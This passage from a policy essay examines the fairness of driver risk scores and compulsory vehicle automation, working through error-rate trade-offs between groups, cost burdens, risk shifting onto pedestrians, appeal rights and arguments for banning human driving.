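US states are inconsistent about which factors car insurers may use. California bans credit scores, according to the newsletter Briefs, but an appeals court there has let insurers keep using marital status, according to Cerulli's *Why Being Single Could Cost You More on Car Insurance* (2026). In March 2026, a New York legislator proposed banning the use of credit scores, zip codes and income, according to Insurance Business' *New York proposes credit score ban, zip code limits in auto insurance*.

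Measured driving is an alternative to all of these. Insurance Journal's *California Bill to Let Insurers to Use Driver Telematics Mulled by Legislature* (2026) describes a proposal to allow discounts for good driving. Driving data reflects conduct more closely, but some of it can still reflect a person's circumstances. A nurse who drives home at 3 a.m. may get a worse score for night driving despite driving carefully.

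### When groups have different levels of risk

A risk score can be equally accurate for two groups by some measures and still wrongly flag a much larger share of the safe drivers in one of them. Suppose each group has 1,000 drivers, of whom 200 are dangerous in group A and 100 in group B. In each group, the score flags 60% of the dangerous drivers, and half of the drivers it flags are dangerous. It therefore wrongly flags 120 of the 800 safe drivers in group A (15%) and 60 of the 900 in group B (about 7%).

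| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous drivers | 200 | 100 |
| Safe drivers | 800 | 900 |
| Dangerous drivers flagged | 120 | 60 |
| Safe drivers flagged | 120 | 60 |
| Share of flagged drivers who are dangerous | 50% | 50% |
| Share of safe drivers flagged | 15% | 6.7% |

A flag means the same thing in both groups, but a safe driver in group A is more than twice as likely to get one. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the general formula. If *p* is the share of a group that is dangerous, *v* is the share of flagged people who are dangerous, and *s* is the share of dangerous people the score flags, then the share of safe people it flags is

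*p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *s*.

Group A's false positive rate is 0.2/0.8 × 0.5/0.5 × 0.6, or 15%. If *v* and *s* are the same for two groups but *p* differs, their false positive rates must differ, unless the score produces no false positives or catches nobody.

The planner could lower group A's rate to 6.7% by flagging fewer of its drivers, but if half of those flagged must still be dangerous, the planner would catch only 53 of the 200 dangerous drivers instead of 120. The people most at risk from the 67 drivers no longer caught may well live near them, and may also belong to group A. If the planner could still catch 120 while flagging only 53 safe drivers, 69% of group A's flagged drivers would be dangerous. Drivers in group B could then complain that the state restricts them on weaker evidence than drivers in group A.

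Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that estimate a probability for each person. If the scores are calibrated within each group, safe people can have the same average score in both groups, and dangerous people can too, only if the groups have the same share of dangerous people or the scores predict perfectly. Even meeting these conditions approximately requires nearly equal shares or nearly perfect prediction. The proof applies to any way of assigning scores, so having a judge estimate the risk doesn't avoid the problem.

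These results help explain a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial score that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. In 2016 ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely to have a high-risk rating as white defendants who did not reoffend. The company that sells COMPAS replied that a high-risk rating was about equally accurate for both groups. Both claims were correct. In the Florida data that Chouldechova analyzed, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants had a recorded new offense within two years. Equalizing the false positive rates while keeping the ratings equally accurate would have meant failing to flag about 70% of the Black defendants who reoffended.

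Automating everyone would equalize the error rates, because it would restrict 100% of the safe drivers in both groups. But it would be worse for safe drivers in group A, only 15% of whom would otherwise be restricted.

The gap between the groups also matters less when a mistake does less harm. If a device costs each safe driver who gets it $2,000 in money and inconvenience, the average loss among all safe drivers is $300 in group A and $133 in group B. With a milder device that costs them $200, the averages are $30 and $13. A planner who can't equalize the error rates can still choose a device that does less harm to people flagged by mistake.

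Records can also make groups look more different than they are. Chouldechova cites FBI figures in which police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so some people with no recorded new offense may have committed one. If police catch members of one group more often, comparing the groups' error rates will be misleading.

Traffic records depend on where police patrol and where cities install cameras. Suppose drivers in two districts speed equally often, but police and cameras catch 2% of offenses in one district and 1% in the other. Drivers in the first district will have twice as many convictions, and a score based on convictions will rate them as riskier. If an agency tests the score against later convictions, the score will seem accurate. Testing it against injury claims would be fairer, because a camera doesn't make a crash more likely to lead to a claim.

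### Who pays and who benefits

A compulsory device that costs $1,200 a year takes 6% of a $20,000 income but 0.6% of a $200,000 income. If offenders have to pay for it, some will lose their licenses because they can't afford it, while equally dangerous drivers with more money keep driving. If the device is free to offenders, taxpayers may reasonably object to paying for someone else's reckless driving. Charging offenders according to income would address both concerns better than a flat fee or a free device.

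Other critics worry that safer automation will reach rich people first. In a 2019 *Nature* article, quoted in *Who benefits from driverless cars (not the poor)* (2019), Ashley Nunes cited research on US road deaths by education. In 1995, the least educated people died at 2.4 times the rate of the most educated, and by 2010 it was 4.3 times. One possible reason is that poorer people tend to own older cars without modern safety features. They therefore have the most to gain from self-driving technology, but only if they can afford it.

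Low-income drivers may find it difficult to switch to autonomous vehicles. *Road safety, health inequity and the imminence of autonomous vehicles*, a commentary first published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, cites an estimate that the hardware alone would cost three times as much as the vehicles low-income households now use, even with mass production. It also suggests that driverless taxis might not be much cheaper than ordinary ones, partly because people still have to oversee them. Shared rides would cost less, but they take longer and arrive less predictably, which is a serious problem for someone whose employer doesn't tolerate lateness.

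Whether selective automation is unfair to the people it selects therefore depends on the machine. A speed limiter is a penalty, but a car that does all the driving may be a privilege, and people will complain if they can't get one. If the state gave such cars to reckless drivers, a careful neighbor with a 15-year-old car could fairly object that the state was rewarding bad driving. The state could avoid this by requiring automation based on risk but subsidizing it based on income, including for people who automate by choice.

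### Who is still in danger

A policy can reduce crashes overall while making some people less safe. Suppose ten risky drivers have 2.0 crashes a year, of which 0.2 involve pedestrians. A machine replaces them and has 0.4 crashes a year, of which 0.3 involve pedestrians. Total crashes fall by 80%, but crashes involving pedestrians rise by 50%.

Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, argue that reducing total harm doesn't excuse shifting risk onto vulnerable or disadvantaged groups. They imagine automated cars that halve road deaths but harm only children getting on or off school buses. Few people would accept that. They also argue that a good overall record doesn't excuse a particular act of negligence, since saving many lives doesn't give a person the right to kill someone.

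A strict rule against shifting risk from one group to another could lead to more deaths. Koopman and Widen quote an example in which automation saves 1,000 car occupants and kills 100 more pedestrians. Rejecting it would protect the pedestrians but result in 900 more deaths overall. They accept that their approach may limit the benefits of automation. A manufacturer can often ease this trade-off by fixing a recurring fault or keeping the cars away from places where it occurs. A planner can spot such problems by calculating comparative risk separately for pedestrians, cyclists, children and the people in the car.

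If most of the people flagged live in the same few districts, their neighbors will encounter far more automated cars than other people do, and will be more exposed to any new faults in them. Koopman and Widen raise a similar concern about testing prototypes in disadvantaged areas, where injured residents may receive less compensation.

### Notice and appeal

People can't contest a restriction unless they know the reasons for it. US insurance rules offer a modest model. According to the NAIC, when credit information contributes to a decision against a customer, the customer generally has the right to be notified, see the credit report and dispute errors. In most states, insurers also can't use a credit-based score as the only reason to raise a price or refuse coverage.

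Taking away a license requires stronger protection for the driver. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), the US Supreme Court ruled that Georgia could not suspend an uninsured driver's license after a crash without first considering whether the driver might be at fault. In *Dixon v. Love* (1977), the Court let Illinois revoke a repeat offender's license without a prior hearing. The driver could have a later one and had already had the chance to contest each conviction in court. This reasoning supports imposing a speed limiter because of convictions much better than it supports imposing one because of a risk score.

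A prediction is harder to challenge than a conviction. A driver accused on the basis of a traffic camera photograph may be able to prove that someone else was at the wheel, but nobody can prove that they won't crash next year. If an appeal only checked the data and the arithmetic, a safe driver would have no way to win. The agency could let flagged drivers offer other evidence, such as several months of recorded driving, before the restriction begins.

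In Europe, the GDPR's limits on solely automated decisions may also apply. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's highest court ruled that calculating a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. By similar reasoning, a licensing agency might not avoid the GDPR's limits by having an official routinely approve decisions based on a risk score.

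A system can't give a pilot advance notice that it is taking control if the pilot has passed out. An emergency takeover is easier to justify than a lasting restriction because it ends when the pilot recovers. But if an agency later uses the takeover to justify a lasting restriction, the pilot should be able to argue that the system misread the situation.

### Taking control from everyone

Sparrow and Howard (2017), in *When human beings are like drunk robots*, argue that human driving should become illegal once driverless cars pose less risk to third parties. People may have a right to risk their own lives, but a much weaker right to risk other people's. That is why the public supports laws against drunk driving. If a machine could make the same trip more safely, a sober driver would add unnecessary risk, as a drunk driver does now.

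Sparrow and Howard recognize that if machines are safer than the average driver but not than careful drivers, making everyone use them would put many careful people in more danger for the benefit of others. They think governments should generally accept such trade-offs when total deaths fall, and they expect machines to become safer than even the best drivers soon after they surpass the average one. Selective automation avoids the trade-off, but this advantage disappears once machines are safer than careful drivers, as Waymo's cars already seem to be in some cities.

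Bhargava and Berkey, in *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving*, argue that driving will become wrong when driverless cars are as available, affordable and useful as ordinary ones and pose less risk to others. Even then, forcing a change overnight would be unfair to people who can't afford it, many of whom would still need the cars they already own to get to work. Bhargava and Berkey would therefore begin by banning the production and sale of new ordinary cars for public roads, and let people keep driving old ones for a time. Sparrow and Howard also expect laws to start with new cars.

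The main objection to a ban is that driving has value beyond getting somewhere. Sparrow and Howard themselves describe it as a way to exercise agency and express personality. Bhargava and Berkey answer that losing the pleasure of driving is a modest sacrifice, and that people could still drive on private roads and race tracks. This is a good answer for people who drive for fun, but it is less convincing for those who want to be able to leave home when the software won't drive, or to travel without a company recording the trip.

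People also disagree about how much risk a driver may impose for the sake of that freedom. In the example with the better machine, a safe driver who keeps control adds only 0.015 crashes a year, which many people would tolerate from a neighbor. If 200 million such drivers kept control, they would cause three million extra crashes a year. Sparrow and Howard add that human drivers make driving harder for driverless cars, which have to predict what people will do. Exempting careful drivers could therefore cause some crashes that don't appear on those drivers' records.

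A ban should also have to do better than measures that leave people in control. Koopman and Widen describe a hypothetical fleet of automated cars with 10% fewer deaths than ordinary cars. The whole improvement comes from automatic emergency braking, and the computer driver makes the cars less safe. In that case, the government should require automatic emergency braking in every car and let people keep driving.
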